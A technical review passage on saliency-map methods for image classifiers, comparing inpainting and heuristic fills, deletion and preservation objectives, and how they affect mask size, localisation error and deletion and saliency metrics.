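Diffusion fills remain rare in methods that need many samples. Afshar and colleagues and Cohen and colleagues use them only to test finished maps. Lindl and colleagues decided against diffusion for LILI because of the computing time diffusion needs, though a two-step model could now fill 1,000 samples in about six minutes. LIME's holes would also suit such a model better than FIDO's scattered ones. On a 512 × 512 image, one of 50 superpixels covers about 5,200 pixels, or roughly 80 cells of Stable Diffusion's internal grid. But LIME typically hides half the image, the upper limit Cohen and colleagues set for their holes.

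Hiding one meaningful region instead of a thousand random ones also saves computation. Aghakishiyeva, Zhou and colleagues (2025) did this in *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* for a network that detects harbour seals in drone photographs. They outlined the detected seals with a segmentation model and used Stable Diffusion to replace them with ice or water. The detector then found no seal in 36 of 44 photographs (81.8%), which they take as evidence that it relies on the animal's shape and not on the surroundings. In some pictures, removing one seal raised the detector's confidence in another.

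Aghakishiyeva and colleagues give the mean confidence in the other eight photographs as 0.108, down from 0.696. The 0.108 appears to be an average over all 44 photographs, with the 36 successes counted as zero. If so, the detector was still about 59% confident in the eight. Either the surroundings were enough for a detection or Stable Diffusion had drawn something like a seal, and the removal test alone can't show which. The method also produces no heatmap, so it can't show which part of a seal matters. They recommend it for validating a model and investigating its failures, not for routine use, because segmentation and diffusion take so much computation even with so few fills per photograph.

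## Filling the object or the background, and the effect on mask size

The inpainter replaces the evidence under the deletion objective and everything around the evidence under the preservation objective. Chang and colleagues chose preservation for FIDO-CA in 2018, and Agarwal and Nguyen chose deletion for MP2-G in 2020, although both groups used DeepFill. Each group expected the other objective to give misleading masks. The choice also affects mask size, because the same inpainter can make a deletion mask larger and a preservation mask smaller.

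### Why the two groups chose opposite objectives

Chang and colleagues preferred preservation because deletion is too easy to satisfy. To lower the probability of "drake", the optimiser only has to raise the probability of any of the other 999 ImageNet classes. Many small changes to an image can do that, and adversarial attacks rely on them. A deletion mask can therefore succeed by introducing such changes, even if it leaves most of the drake in view. A preservation mask has to keep one class likely while most of the photograph is missing, which an accidental pattern is much less likely to do.

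The evidence is a set of example photographs in which the deletion maps had more stray marks than the preservation maps, especially when the fill was the mean colour. This suggests that stray marks are less of a problem with an inpainter. A flat colour creates a sharp edge around the hole, and the optimiser can use such edges to form shapes. DeepFill blends the hole into its surroundings, which makes these shapes harder to form, though the optimiser could still exploit flaws in the fill.

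Chang and colleagues also suggest that background texture may be easier for an inpainter to generate. Agarwal and Nguyen tested inpainting on 50 validation photographs from ImageNet's bird classes. They outlined each bird with a segmentation network, then ran DeepFill once to fill in the bird and once to fill in the background. Filling in the bird gave believable scenes without a bird, while filling in the background gave scenery that contained feathers or beaks copied from the bird.

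DeepFill's attention layer probably causes this, because it copies from the visible patches even when none is a good match. With the constant λ = 10 from the earlier example and similarity scores of only 0.2, 0.15 and 0.1, the weights are about 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. If only the bird is visible, all three patches come from the bird. The hole is also three times the size of the largest in DeepFill's training if the bird takes up a quarter of the photograph.

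The two claims about backgrounds are compatible. DeepFill extends a background well when part of it is visible. Deletion usually leaves plenty of background in view, but a preservation mask may leave none.

It is unclear how much this harms FIDO-CA. Agarwal and Nguyen judged the images by eye and did not measure the classifier's response to them. They also kept the whole bird and nothing else, whereas a FIDO-CA mask can keep patches of the surroundings, which DeepFill can copy instead of feathers. Where DeepFill copies feathers, the mask will probably be too small. The extra feathers may raise the score for the bird's class, so the optimiser can drop parts of the real bird that the classifier would otherwise need.

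Agarwal and Nguyen also note that MP2-G beat FIDO-CA on all of their accuracy measures, and they take this as confirmation that deletion is the better objective for an inpainter. But the two methods also differ in their search, grid and stopping rule. MP2, the version that uses blur, had a lower localisation error than FIDO-CA too, so that advantage doesn't depend on combining deletion with DeepFill. A better test would run both objectives with the same search and inpainter, but neither group published such a comparison.

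### Growing and inserted objects in newer inpainters

Diffusion models also have trouble drawing a background around an isolated object. In *Salient Object-Aware Background Generation using Text-Guided Diffusion Models* (2024), Eshratifar, Soares and colleagues gave several models a cut-out object and a text prompt, and had them generate the rest of the picture. The models often extended the object beyond its outline, for example by giving tables longer legs or turning a bench into a bed. Eshratifar and colleagues attribute this to training, which teaches inpainting models to fill in missing parts of a picture rather than build a scene around an object.

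They measured this growth by outlining the object before and after with Segment Anything, a general segmentation model, and subtracting the first area from the second. On ImageNet, the average growth was 0.12 for the inpainting version of Stable Diffusion 2, which presumably means 12% of the image. They then trained an additional network that takes the object's outline as input, which reduced the growth to 0.04. Across five datasets, the average reduction was 3.6-fold.

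Their model might handle Agarwal and Nguyen's complete birds well, but it could be wrong for a preservation mask, because extending the object is an error only if the whole object is already visible. If the mask keeps only a goose's head, a body belongs next to it, and an inpainter that treats the outline of the head as the edge of the object would leave the body out.

Deletion is difficult with these models because they sometimes insert an unwanted object into the hole. *Aligned Stable Inpainting* (2026) traces this to the interaction of the initial noise, the visible part of the image and the user's prompt. Training also contributes, because developers typically pair random holes with a caption for the whole image, which may name an object that isn't in the hole. If the inpainting model inserts another object of the class under study, the classifier's score for that class stays high and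 the deletion mask has to grow.

### A goose with two parts

An invented example shows how one inpainter can have opposite effects on the two kinds of mask. Suppose a classifier's evidence for "goose" consists of a head and a body:

| Visible in the image | Probability of "goose" |
|---|---|
| Head and body | 0.95 |
| Head only | 0.90 |
| Body only | 0.60 |
| Neither | 0.05 |

A grey fill gives exactly these values if the grey itself has no effect on the classifier. The inpainter redraws a missing head 80% of the time if the body is visible, and a missing body 90% of the time if the head is visible. If neither is visible, it draws background. Its average results are:

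head hidden: 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.88

body hidden: 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.90 = 0.945

Suppose a deletion search must bring the probability below 0.65. Replacing the head with grey is enough, because the probability falls to 0.60. Inpainting the head lowers it only to 0.88, so the search must replace both parts. Now suppose a preservation search must keep the probability at 0.94 or more. With a grey fill, it must keep both parts, because keeping only the head gives 0.90. With inpainting, keeping only the head gives 0.945, which is enough. Inpainting therefore enlarges the deletion region from one part to two and shrinks the preservation region from two parts to one.

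The same thing happens whenever the classifier scores the inpainted image at least as high as the image with a heuristic fill, such as grey, for every possible hole. Any hole that pushes the inpainted image's score below a threshold then pushes the grey image's score below it too, so the smallest deletion region can't be smaller with inpainting than with grey. Likewise, the smallest region that keeps the score above the threshold can't be larger with inpainting. The condition may not hold for blur. DeepFill removed birds better than blur did in the 2020 test, so replacing blur with DeepFill may well make a deletion mask smaller.

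When Agarwal and Nguyen hid part of the freight car in their example, DeepFill completed the car, but when they hid all of it, DeepFill drew the scene without a car. In a goose photograph from Chang and colleagues, FIDO-CA found a small region that kept the classifier's score high while DeepFill filled the rest. When they hid the head and body parts of that region by hand, the score fell, so DeepFill could not replace the evidence in those parts.

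The redraw rates in the example are high for inpainters of that period. *Perceptual Artifacts Localization for Inpainting* (2022) leaves out holes that cover only part of an object, on the grounds that no method at the time could fill them properly. But the deletion result holds even at a low rate. If the inpainter redraws the head with probability r, the average is 0.60 + 0.35r, which exceeds 0.65 once r is above about 0.14. The preservation result requires a rate of at least 80% for the body. A mediocre inpainter could therefore enlarge the deletion mask without shrinking the preservation mask.

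DeepFill produces only one completion per hole, so a deletion search over many similar photographs would replace both parts in 80% of them and only the head in the other 20%.

The example uses thresholds, as MP2-G does. With a size penalty, as in FIDO, the effect is harder to predict. Suppose the body is twice as large as the head, and replacing an area the size of the head adds λ to the deletion loss. The optimiser chooses the region with the lowest total of probability and penalty:

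| Region replaced | Grey, λ = 0.29 | Inpainter, λ = 0.29 | Grey, λ = 0.32 | Inpainter, λ = 0.32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Head | 0.89 | 1.17 | 0.92 | 1.20 |
| Body | 1.48 | 1.53 | 1.54 | 1.59 |
| Both | 0.92 | 0.92 | 1.01 | 1.01 |

With a grey fill, the optimiser replaces only the head at both λ = 0.29 and λ = 0.32. With the inpainter, replacing the head alone is no longer worth the penalty, so the optimiser replaces the whole goose at λ = 0.29 and nothing at λ = 0.32. The result of comparing mask sizes at a single penalty can therefore depend heavily on the penalty chosen.

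### How many pixels FIDO-CA needs

Chang and colleagues compared maps by counting how many pixels they had to replace to lower the classifier's score. They used 1,533 random ImageNet validation images that their ResNet classified correctly. As in the deletion metric, they replaced the highest-scored pixels first, but they filled the growing hole with DeepFill. They expressed the fall in log-odds as a share of the fall after replacing every pixel, so that images with different starting scores could be compared. For example, if the log-odds start at 4.6 (a probability of 0.99) and end at −6.9 (0.001), half of the fall brings them to −1.15, or a probability of 0.24.

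FIDO-CA needed the fewest pixels removed to produce a given fall in the classifier's score, but the test is partly circular because DeepFill both helped make FIDO-CA's maps and filled the holes in the test. A preservation map made with DeepFill tends to leave out pixels that DeepFill can restore and give high values to those it can't. Removing the high-valued pixels therefore lowers the classifier's score the most when DeepFill fills the holes, but another inpainter might restore them easily.

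Chang and colleagues acknowledge that the test may favour FIDO-CA. They answer that the FIDO maps made without DeepFill, using the local average or the VAE, also beat those made with heuristic fills. This is a good reason to think that fills based on the visible pixels generally do better in this test. But it can't show that DeepFill is better than the VAE, since a test with VAE fills might reverse their order.

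Another weakness of the comparison with Fong and Vedaldi's continuous masks is that both methods used the same size penalty, although the older method needed one about five times as high to produce comparable maps. If the penalty is too low, a continuous mask probably gives nearly equal scores to large areas, so the test removes pixels from those areas in a fairly arbitrary order. Chang and colleagues repeated the count with continuous masks that also used DeepFill, and FIDO-CA still did substantially better at every threshold they tried. The inpainter can't explain this lead because both methods used it, but an unsuitable penalty might.

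The count also uses deletion to evaluate preservation maps. In a photograph of two geese, a preservation map may mark only one. Removing that goose leaves the other in view, so the classifier's score may barely fall. The count therefore measures how much evidence the highest-scored pixels contain when DeepFill fills the hole, not the size of the smallest deletion region.

### A trained masker with several fills

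Phang, Park and Geras (2020) make the most direct comparison of mask sizes in *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability*. Like Dabkowski and Gal, they trained a second network, the masker, to produce a mask in a single run rather than optimising a new one for each photograph. The masker takes the internal activations of a ResNet-50 classifier, but not the correct label, and returns a mask M with values near 1 in the region it marks as important.

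Their best versions trained the masker on both objectives at once:

minimise: 0.5 × L_in(Φ(x, M)) + 0.5 × L_out(Φ(x, 1 − M)) + penalties on the size and roughness of M

The image Φ(x, M) keeps the marked region and replaces the rest, so L_in is the preservation part of the loss. It is low when the classifier still gives the correct class a high probability. The image Φ(x, 1 − M) replaces the marked region, so L_out is the deletion part. Phang and colleagues tried two versions of L_out. One minimises the probability of the correct class, and the other maximises the entropy of the classifier's output:

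H = −Σ p_k log p_k, with the sum over all 1,000 classes

The entropy is 0 when the classifier is certain of one class and 6.9 when all classes are equally likely. Maximising it makes the adversarial shortcut that worried Chang and colleagues less useful, because high entropy requires the classifier to be unsure among many classes. If replacing a drake makes the classifier 99% sure of "teapot", the probability of "drake" is close to zero, but the entropy is only about 0.1.

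Training penalizes the masker for larger masks only on images where the mask has its intended effect on the classifier. For preservation, the classifier must still give the correct label, and for deletion it must give a wrong one.

Phang and colleagues trained maskers against either a fixed classifier or a pool of 30 saved versions of a classifier that continued to train on masked images. They abbreviate the second setting as "CA", for classifier-agnostic, whereas in FIDO-CA the letters stand for DeepFill's contextual attention. A masker trained against the pool finds regions that could be useful to any classifier, and they warn that it may be inadequate for explaining a particular one. The fixed classifier is therefore the more relevant setting for explanations.

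They first tested the objectives without an inpainter, setting hidden pixels to zero. With a fixed classifier, both versions of deletion did extremely poorly on their own, while preservation did about as well as with the retrained classifiers. This supports Chang and colleagues' warning about deletion, at least for a constant fill. Combining preservation with deletion gave the best maps in both settings.

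In the combined loss, the entropy version of deletion did better than the class-probability version. With a fixed classifier, entropy gave a lower localisation error (35.7% compared with 38.0%), even though its masks were larger, covering an average of 35.5% of the image compared with 11.6%. Smaller masks are therefore not necessarily better. Phang and colleagues tuned the penalties separately for the two versions, which may explain part of the size difference.

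Phang and colleagues then added three fills to the combined loss with entropy. These were a blur, DeepFill, and DFNet, which is an inpainting network trained on irregular holes. The masker now used only the last two of the classifier's five blocks of layers, which had worked at least about as well as using all five. The results come from 50,000 labelled images that they held out from ImageNet's training set. Mask size is the average mask value. Most values were near 0 or 1, so this average is close to the share of the image that the mask marks.

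| Fill | Mask size, fixed classifier | Localisation error, fixed classifier | Mask size, retrained classifiers | Localisation error, retrained classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (zeros) | 37.8% | 36.1% | 46.4% | 33.2% |
| Blur | 36.5% | 36.2% | 42.8% | 34.2% |
| DeepFill | 42.4% | 39.4% | 46.7% | 33.6% |
| DFNet | 32.7% | 39.6% | 32.3% | 38.7% |

With a fixed classifier, DeepFill enlarged the average mask by 4.6 percentage points and DFNet reduced it by 5.1, so inpainting doesn't have one consistent effect on mask size. The goose example suggests a reason. The combined loss includes both the deletion and preservation objectives, and a fill that restores missing parts pushes masks to be larger under deletion and smaller under preservation. The deletion objective may have had more influence with DeepFill, and the preservation objective with DFNet. Phang and colleagues didn't test the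 inpainters with each objective separately, so their results can't confirm this.

Localisation error rose by more than 3 points with both inpainters, although one enlarged the masks and the other shrank them, so mask size alone can't explain the rise. Part of it may come from the penalties, which Phang and colleagues had tuned without a fill and didn't retune when they added one. DFNet did improve the saliency metric.

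DeepFill made almost no difference with the retrained classifiers. Phang and colleagues explain that a classifier trained on masked images learns to handle their unnatural appearance, so inpainting helps less. Retraining is another way to handle off-distribution images, but it changes the classifier, which is a serious drawback if the goal is to explain the original one. DFNet still reduced mask size from 46.4% to 32.3% with the retrained classifiers, so familiarity with masked images can't be the whole explanation.

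Phang and colleagues also tried binary masks with DeepFill, using the Concrete distribution as FIDO does. With a fixed classifier, the average mask grew from 42.4% to 56.3% and the localisation error rose from 39.4% to 42.9%. DeepFill had worked much better with binary masks than with continuous ones in Chang and colleagues' ablation, but the masker's continuous masks were already nearly binary. Sampling binary masks therefore offered little benefit, and the sampling noise may have made training harder.

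Using a trained masker also moves all the fills into training. Phang and colleagues trained each masker on the equivalent of 3.4 passes through about 1.2 million photographs. With an inpainter, each photograph needs two fills per pass, one for each objective, or more than 8 million in total. Explaining a new photograph then takes one run of the masker and no fills. FIDO needs at least 1,200 fills per photograph, so the masker requires fewer fills overall when there are more than about 7,000 photographs to explain.

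Another experiment by Phang and colleagues raises doubts about localisation error as a measure of explanations. They trained a masker on only 10 photographs per class, without an inpainter and against retrained classifiers. Its localisation error was just 0.7 percentage points higher than that of a masker trained for the same number of steps on the full training set. They suggest that researchers should therefore reconsider both the methods and the measures. The later layers of a classifier may already indicate where the object is, so a masker could score well by learning to extract that location, even if the classifier relies on only part of the object.

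### Small preservation masks without an inpainter

Very small masks don't require a generative fill. In *What Pixels Are Enough?*, Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026) optimised preservation masks with two heuristic fills made from the photograph itself. One was a strong blur, and the other was a heavily distorted copy with random rotation, swirls, changed colours and rectangular cut-outs. Their loss closely resembles the rate-distortion loss, with the penalty applied to a size budget for the mask.

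For class probability, the average mask budget was between 1.0% and 1.7% of the image, depending on the classifier. With the rest of the image blurred, the classifiers still gave the class an average probability between 0.85 and 0.96. These mask sizes are averages over only ten photographs, but they are far below those in Phang and colleagues' study. However, Trędowicz and colleagues looked only for a sufficient region, whereas a masker trained on both objectives also has to mark evidence that, if left visible, would still identify the object.

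The fill probably helps to keep these masks so small. Where the mask is zero, the replacement pixel is a mixture

α × distorted copy + (1 − α) × blurred copy

and α is also the mask's size budget. With a budget of 1.5%, the replacement is therefore 98.5% blur, which can leave evidence for the class in place, as Agarwal and Nguyen's fully blurred photographs showed, though Trędowicz and colleagues used a stronger blur. A few sharp pixels may be enough if the blur around them still shows the rough shape and colours of the object.

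Trędowicz and colleagues also tested their maps with a different fill, which estimates missing pixels from their neighbours and adds noise. For ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, keeping the highest-scored 10% of pixels gave an average class probability of 74.2%, compared with 56.4% for the best of the other methods. With blur as the fill, keeping just 1.5% of pixels had given the same classifier a probability of 96.0%. The two tests used different sets of images, which may explain part of the gap. Still, the result is consistent with Trędowicz and colleagues' warning that their masks depend on the fill and that the region each mask keeps is sufficient only together with that fill. The region a FIDO-CA mask keeps is likewise sufficient only together with what DeepFill draws around it.

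## Effects on localisation, deletion and saliency scores

A fill that shrinks a preservation mask can worsen localisation error while improving the saliency metric. The largest comparison of fills, published by Chang and colleagues in 2018, shows both effects. They ran FIDO with six fills on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, using a ResNet classifier. For both measures, they drew the smallest rectangle around all pixels with a keep-probability above 0.5. Lower is better in both columns.

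| Source of the rectangle | Localisation error | Saliency metric |
|---|---|---|
| FIDO, grey | 53.1% | 0.836 |
| FIDO, blur | 51.6% | 0.766 |
| FIDO, random values | 50.8% | 0.728 |
| FIDO, local average | 46.7% | 0.543 |
| FIDO, VAE | 50.2% | 0.433 |
| FIDO-CA (DeepFill) | 57.0% | −0.021 |
| Dabkowski and Gal's trained masker | 47.8% | 0.076 |
| Grad-CAM | 41.9% | 0.433 |
| Centred box, half the image | 46.9% | 0.414 |
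| Whole image | 59.7% | 1.029 |
| Box drawn by people | 0.0% | 0.392 |

Grad-CAM is a popular method that builds a coarse heatmap from gradients at a late layer of the network. The centred box is the same for every photograph and does not use the classifier, yet only one of the six FIDO versions had a lower localisation error. That version used local averaging, and its error was 0.2 points lower, which is about the size of the sampling error.

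DeepFill had the worst localisation error of the six fills but by far the best saliency metric. The typical ratio of rectangle area to class probability was about 2.4 times as large with grey as with DeepFill. DeepFill's localisation result was worse than the ablation on 1,000 images suggested. In that ablation, FIDO-CA had an error of 52.1% and did slightly better than random values, but on the full set it did 6 points worse than random values.

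### How a compact map fails one test and passes the other

The two columns don't simply run in opposite directions. From grey through blur and random values to local averaging, both scores improve. From local averaging through the VAE to DeepFill, the saliency metric keeps improving while localisation gets worse. The size of the rectangle could explain both halves of this pattern. Suppose the labelled box covers 40% of a photograph, and the classifier gives the class a probability of 0.8 for each of three crops:

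| Rectangle | Area | IoU with the labelled box | Localisation | Saliency metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Around the object and a distant speck | 90% | 0.44 | Fails | 0.12 |
| Around the object with a margin | 60% | 0.67 | Passes | −0.29 |
| Around the head only | 15% | 0.38 | Fails | −1.67 |

A rectangle that contains the whole labelled box passes the localisation test if its area is less than twice that of the box, while a rectangle inside the box passes only if it covers more than half of it. Localisation therefore favours rectangles close to the size of the box, whereas the saliency metric gives better scores to smaller rectangles, down to 5% of the image, as long as the classifier still recognises the crop.

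Grey and blur probably produced too many rectangles of the first kind. Their saliency scores aren't far from the whole image's score of 1.029, and Chang and colleagues saw more stray marks in their maps. DeepFill probably produced many rectangles of the third kind. Its score is well below the 0.392 for boxes drawn by people, so its crops must have been smaller than those boxes, easier to recognise, or both.

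The boxes drawn by people also show that the two measures want different things. They have no localisation error by definition, but they do worse on the saliency metric than FIDO-CA and the trained masker. *Black-Box Saliency Map Generation Using Bayesian Optimisation* (2020) treats this as a fault of the saliency metric, because a map of an entire dog scores worse than a map of just its face. It proposes a ratio instead:

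r = sum of the map's scores inside the labelled box ÷ sum of all its scores

This ratio does not penalise a map for marking only the face, but it also gives a perfect score of 1 to a map with a single bright pixel anywhere on the dog.

Chang and colleagues had already used a similar measure. On 1,971 images, they computed the share of the region above 0.5 that lay outside the labelled box, and FIDO-CA had the smallest share of the six fills. They plot this result but don't give the values. It supports the view that FIDO-CA's rectangles failed because they were too small, not because they were in the wrong place. However, they call the pixels outside the box artefacts, which assumes that the classifier doesn't use an object's surroundings, while elsewhere in the paper they credit FIDO-CA with finding relevant context outside the object.

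The table compares FIDO and Grad-CAM unfairly. For Grad-CAM and two other gradient methods, Chang and colleagues tuned the threshold on separate images to minimise localisation error, while they kept FIDO's at 0.5. This tuning helps Grad-CAM in the first column but may hurt it in the second, because a threshold chosen to match whole objects gives larger crops. The comparison among the six fills doesn't have this problem because they share a threshold, although that threshold may suit some fills better than others.

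### The results of 2020

Agarwal and Nguyen tested eight methods on 4,000 correctly classified images, 2,000 from ImageNet and 2,000 from Places365. Their results favour inpainting much more consistently. They measured localisation only on ImageNet because Places365 labels whole scenes. Lower scores are better in every column of the table, and MP is Fong and Vedaldi's original blur-mask method. The baseline is a box around the whole image for localisation and a random attribution map for the other measures.

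| Method | Localisation error | Deletion, ImageNet | Deletion, Places365 | Saliency, ImageNet | Saliency, Places365 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 39.7% | 0.208 | 0.215 | 0.329 | 1.117 |
| Grey patch | 41.9% | 0.200 | 0.256 | 0.377 | 1.131 |
| SP-G | 38.95% | 0.177 | 0.194 | 0.312 | 1.115 |
| LIME | 28.05% | 0.136 | 0.192 | 0.119 | 0.960 |
| LIME-G | 26.55% | 0.117 | 0.158 | 0.116 | 0.957 |
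| MP | 29.35% | 0.165 | 0.201 | 0.118 | 1.041 |
| MP2 | 24.4% | 0.153 | 0.198 | 0.089 | 0.933 |
| MP2-G | 24.03% | 0.131 | 0.187 | 0.054 | 0.916 |
| FIDO-CA | 27.9% | 0.164 | 0.199 | 0.107 | 0.926 |

Each of the three inpainting versions scored better than its counterpart on all five measures, though some of the differences are tiny. LIME and LIME-G, for example, are practically equal on the saliency metric. Agarwal and Nguyen attribute this to the size of the superpixels, since the most important pixels probably fall in the same superpixels whichever fill LIME uses. The paper's text states that MP2-G beat every other method on the deletion metric, but in its table LIME-G has the lower (better) score on both datasets.

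The sliding patch gained the most in localisation, 2.95 points, but it started from a very poor score. With grey fill, it did worse than a box around the whole image, and its maps did worse than random ones on three of the other four measures. It is unclear whether the inpainted version, SP-G, beats the whole-image box, because the paper gives two error figures for that box. SP-G is ahead by 0.75 points if the table's 39.7% is right, but behind by 0.39 if the caption's 38.56% is right.

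The caption is probably out of date. The figure of 38.56% also appears in an earlier version of the study, *Removing Input Features via a Generative Model to Explain Their Attributions* (Agarwal, Schonfeld and Nguyen, 2019), which used a different selection of images. It also can't be the error on exactly 2,000 images, because that would be a multiple of 0.05%. The 24.03% for MP2-G isn't a multiple of 0.05% either, which suggests that this method ran on a slightly different number of images.

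The conflict between localisation and saliency in Chang and colleagues' table does not appear here, perhaps partly because of how the thresholds were chosen. For each method, Agarwal and Nguyen set the threshold as a fraction of the map's maximum and chose the best fraction for each measure separately on 1,000 held-out images. The same map can therefore produce a large rectangle for localisation and a small one for the saliency metric, whereas FIDO used a single threshold of 0.5 for both.

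### What the inpainter contributed to MP2-G

Most of MP2-G's gain in localisation came from the greedy search. DeepFill added only 0.37 points, or about seven photographs in 2,000. That gap would be distinguishable from chance only if MP2 and MP2-G had disagreed on no more than about a dozen photographs, and they very likely disagreed on many more. LIME's gain of 1.5 points, or 30 photographs, is also uncertain, but the sliding patch's gain is probably real.

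On the other measures, DeepFill's share of the improvement from MP to MP2-G was larger:

| Measure | Total improvement | From the new search | From DeepFill | DeepFill's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Localisation error | 5.32 points | 4.95 points | 0.37 points | 7% |
| Deletion, ImageNet | 0.034 | 0.012 | 0.022 | 64% |
| Deletion, Places365 | 0.014 | 0.003 | 0.011 | 76% |
| Saliency, ImageNet | 0.064 | 0.029 | 0.035 | 55% |
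| Saliency, Places365 | 0.126 | 0.108 | 0.018 | 14% |

DeepFill mattered for deletion but hardly at all for localisation, possibly because MP2 sometimes produces masks that cover the whole image. Using DeepFill probably prevents many of these masks. Such a mask gives no useful order in which to remove pixels, so its deletion score should be close to that of a random map. For localisation, it gives a box around the whole image, which counts as correct for about 60% of these photographs, so preventing these masks improves the localisation score little.

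These shares also depend on the order of the changes, since DeepFill was added second. The 2020 paper has no figures for DeepFill inside the original search, but the 2019 version does. In those results, replacing blur with DeepFill in MP raised the localisation error slightly, from 29.98% to 30.43%. The maps were also less consistent when Agarwal and colleagues varied the method's settings, with an average SSIM of 0.356 versus 0.673 for blur. An inpainter alone therefore did not improve MP, and most of the localisation gain did not require one.

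### Two localisation errors for FIDO-CA

FIDO-CA has a localisation error of 57.0% in Chang and colleagues' paper and 27.9% in Agarwal and Nguyen's. Agarwal and Nguyen ran the released code with nearly the same settings, so most of the gap must come from differences in the localisation test.

One cause is the choice of photographs. Chang and colleagues used the full validation set, including images that the classifier got wrong, while Agarwal and Nguyen used only correctly classified ones. The 2019 version of Agarwal and Nguyen's study also excluded photographs with more than one object, and their 2020 description of the FIDO-CA runs still refers to that filtered set. The whole-image box gives an idea of how much easier their photographs were, because it passes only if a labelled object fills more than half of the picture. It failed on 59.7% of Chang and colleagues' images and 39.7% of Agarwal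 and Nguyen's. That is a difference of 20 points for a method that ignores the content of the photograph, compared with 29 points for FIDO-CA.

The threshold probably explains much of the rest. If a fixed threshold of 0.5 marks only a goose's head, a lower one may add enough of the body for the box to count as correct. A very low threshold produces a box close to the whole image, so tuning can prevent the worst results for a compact map. FIDO-CA beat the whole-image box by 2.7 points with the fixed threshold and by 11.8 with the tuned one. Agarwal and Nguyen's plot of localisation error against the threshold has an axis from 20% to 95%, which gives some idea of how much the threshold matters.

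No published test changes one of these conditions at a time, so the split is rough. The saliency results are harder to reconcile, because using correctly classified images and tuning the threshold should both have lowered FIDO-CA's score, but it rose from −0.021 to 0.107. Larger objects may need larger crops, but this probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

Other methods show similar differences between papers. Dabkowski and Gal reported a localisation error of 36.7% for their masker on ResNet-50, but Chang and colleagues measured 47.8% with the released model. Localisation errors from different papers therefore can't be compared, even for the same method on ImageNet.

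### What a labelled box can show

People draw ImageNet's bounding boxes without reference to any classifier, so localisation error combines mistakes in the saliency map with the classifier's use of context outside the box. For example, a method that always outlined the polar bear in a photo would score well even if the classifier relied only on the surrounding snow.

Comparing fills on the same classifier and photographs removes part of this problem, since the network's use of context stays constant, but the box test still favours rectangles the size of the object. In the examples where SP-G did worst relative to the grey patch, Agarwal and Nguyen saw that its map highlighted a distinctive feature of the object. Such a map may well have been the better explanation, even though it scored lower on the box test.

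Bounding boxes are still useful as a rough check. If a fill produces specks all over the picture, as grey did in FIDO, the rectangles drawn around the map become too large and the localisation error rises. The share of the map outside the object's box measures this scatter more directly, because it doesn't require the map to cover the whole object. Neither measure can show whether a map that marks only the beak is more or less faithful than one that marks the entire bird, because that depends on how the classifier uses the beak. Testing this means masking part of the image, which again requires choosing a fill.

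### Grey pixels in the deletion metric

The deletion metric uses the classifier's behaviour, but it fills the removed pixels with a single colour, which makes the test images off-distribution, as Agarwal and colleagues acknowledged in 2019. The code released with the metric, which Agarwal and Nguyen used, sets these pixels to zero, which represents ImageNet's average colour, a grey, in the classifier's input.

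An invented example shows how this can put two maps in the wrong order. A classifier gives a photograph of a heron a probability of 0.9, and the experimenter removes the top quarter of the pixels according to each map:

| Map | Probability with grey | Probability with a good inpainter |
|---|---|---|
| A, scattered over the bird and the reeds | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| B, the bird in one piece | 0.3 | 0.2 |

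With a grey fill, the deletion metric would rank map A above map B, at least at this step, because map A's scattered patches disrupt the classifier across the whole picture, even though most of the evidence can still be inferred from the pixels in between. Map B removes more of the evidence, but the grey hole still has the outline of a heron.

The random maps in the 2020 results suggest that such disruption is substantial. Removing pixels in a random order gave an area of 0.208 on ImageNet, hardly worse than the grey-patch method's 0.200. If the probability had started at 0.8 and fallen in a straight line, that area would mean it reached zero with about half of the pixels still in place. In Chang and colleagues' test of randomly hidden pixels, the classifier's confidence fell much less when DeepFill filled the gaps than when grey did. Much of the fall in a deletion curve may therefore come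 from the grey pixels rather than from the loss of what they replaced.

This bias should favour LIME and the grey patch, because both use the same fill as the test to make their maps. LIME-G and SP-G still had better deletion scores, which makes their result more convincing.

Inpainting made LIME's deletion score worse on both datasets in the 2019 version of the study (from 0.109 to 0.127 and from 0.112 to 0.137), but better on both in the 2020 version. In 2019, Agarwal and colleagues also reported the insertion metric, which adds the highest-scored pixels first and rewards a fast rise in probability. Inpainting lowered that score for the sliding patch and the blur masks on both datasets. They concluded that none of the deletion or insertion differences were significant. The 2020 paper replaced insertion with the saliency metric, so its uniformly better results for inpainting come from a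 somewhat different set of measures.

Some later papers run the deletion test with several fills so that the result depends less on any one of them. *Negative Flux Aggregation to Estimate Feature Attributions* (2023) runs it once with black pixels and once with a blurred copy, then averages the scores. It adds blur because removing the most important pixels can create sharp edges and move the image off-distribution. Blur softens the edges but leaves some evidence in place, so the average is affected by both the edges from the black pixels and the evidence left by the blur. Averaging can also hide disagreement between the fills. A map that scores 0.15 with one fill and 0.45 with the other gets the same average as a map that scores 0.25 and 0.35.

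### Later benchmarks

Researchers have kept using heuristic fills in these tests. *Learn to Rank* (2026) scores maps for vision transformers and for ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, using black, average-colour and blurred fills. It gives tables for each fill and curves averaged over all three, so readers can check whether a method ranks first with every fill.

The term "deletion" can now refer to different tests. *DAVE* (2026), a method for vision transformers, counts the flattest deletion curve as the best, which makes sense only if the test removes the least important pixels first, the reverse of the usual order.

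Some papers measure localisation with grids of photographs instead of labelled boxes. The experimenter joins several images of different classes into one picture and measures how much of the map for a class falls on the image of that class. This avoids favouring maps that cover whole objects, since a map that highlights only a beak can still get a full score. DAVE scored 60.19% on such a test with the transformer ViT-B/16, 1.79 points more than the next best method.

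*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) also uses a stricter version of the grid test, in which the other images are disconnected from the output for the class, so any score they receive is certainly wrong. Occlusion does well on this test because hiding a disconnected image can't change the output. Any fill that changes only the hidden pixels would do well for the same reason, so the strict version reveals little difference between grey and inpainted fills. The ordinary grid could reveal a difference, but an inpainter trained on single photographs might copy a neighbouring image's content across the border.

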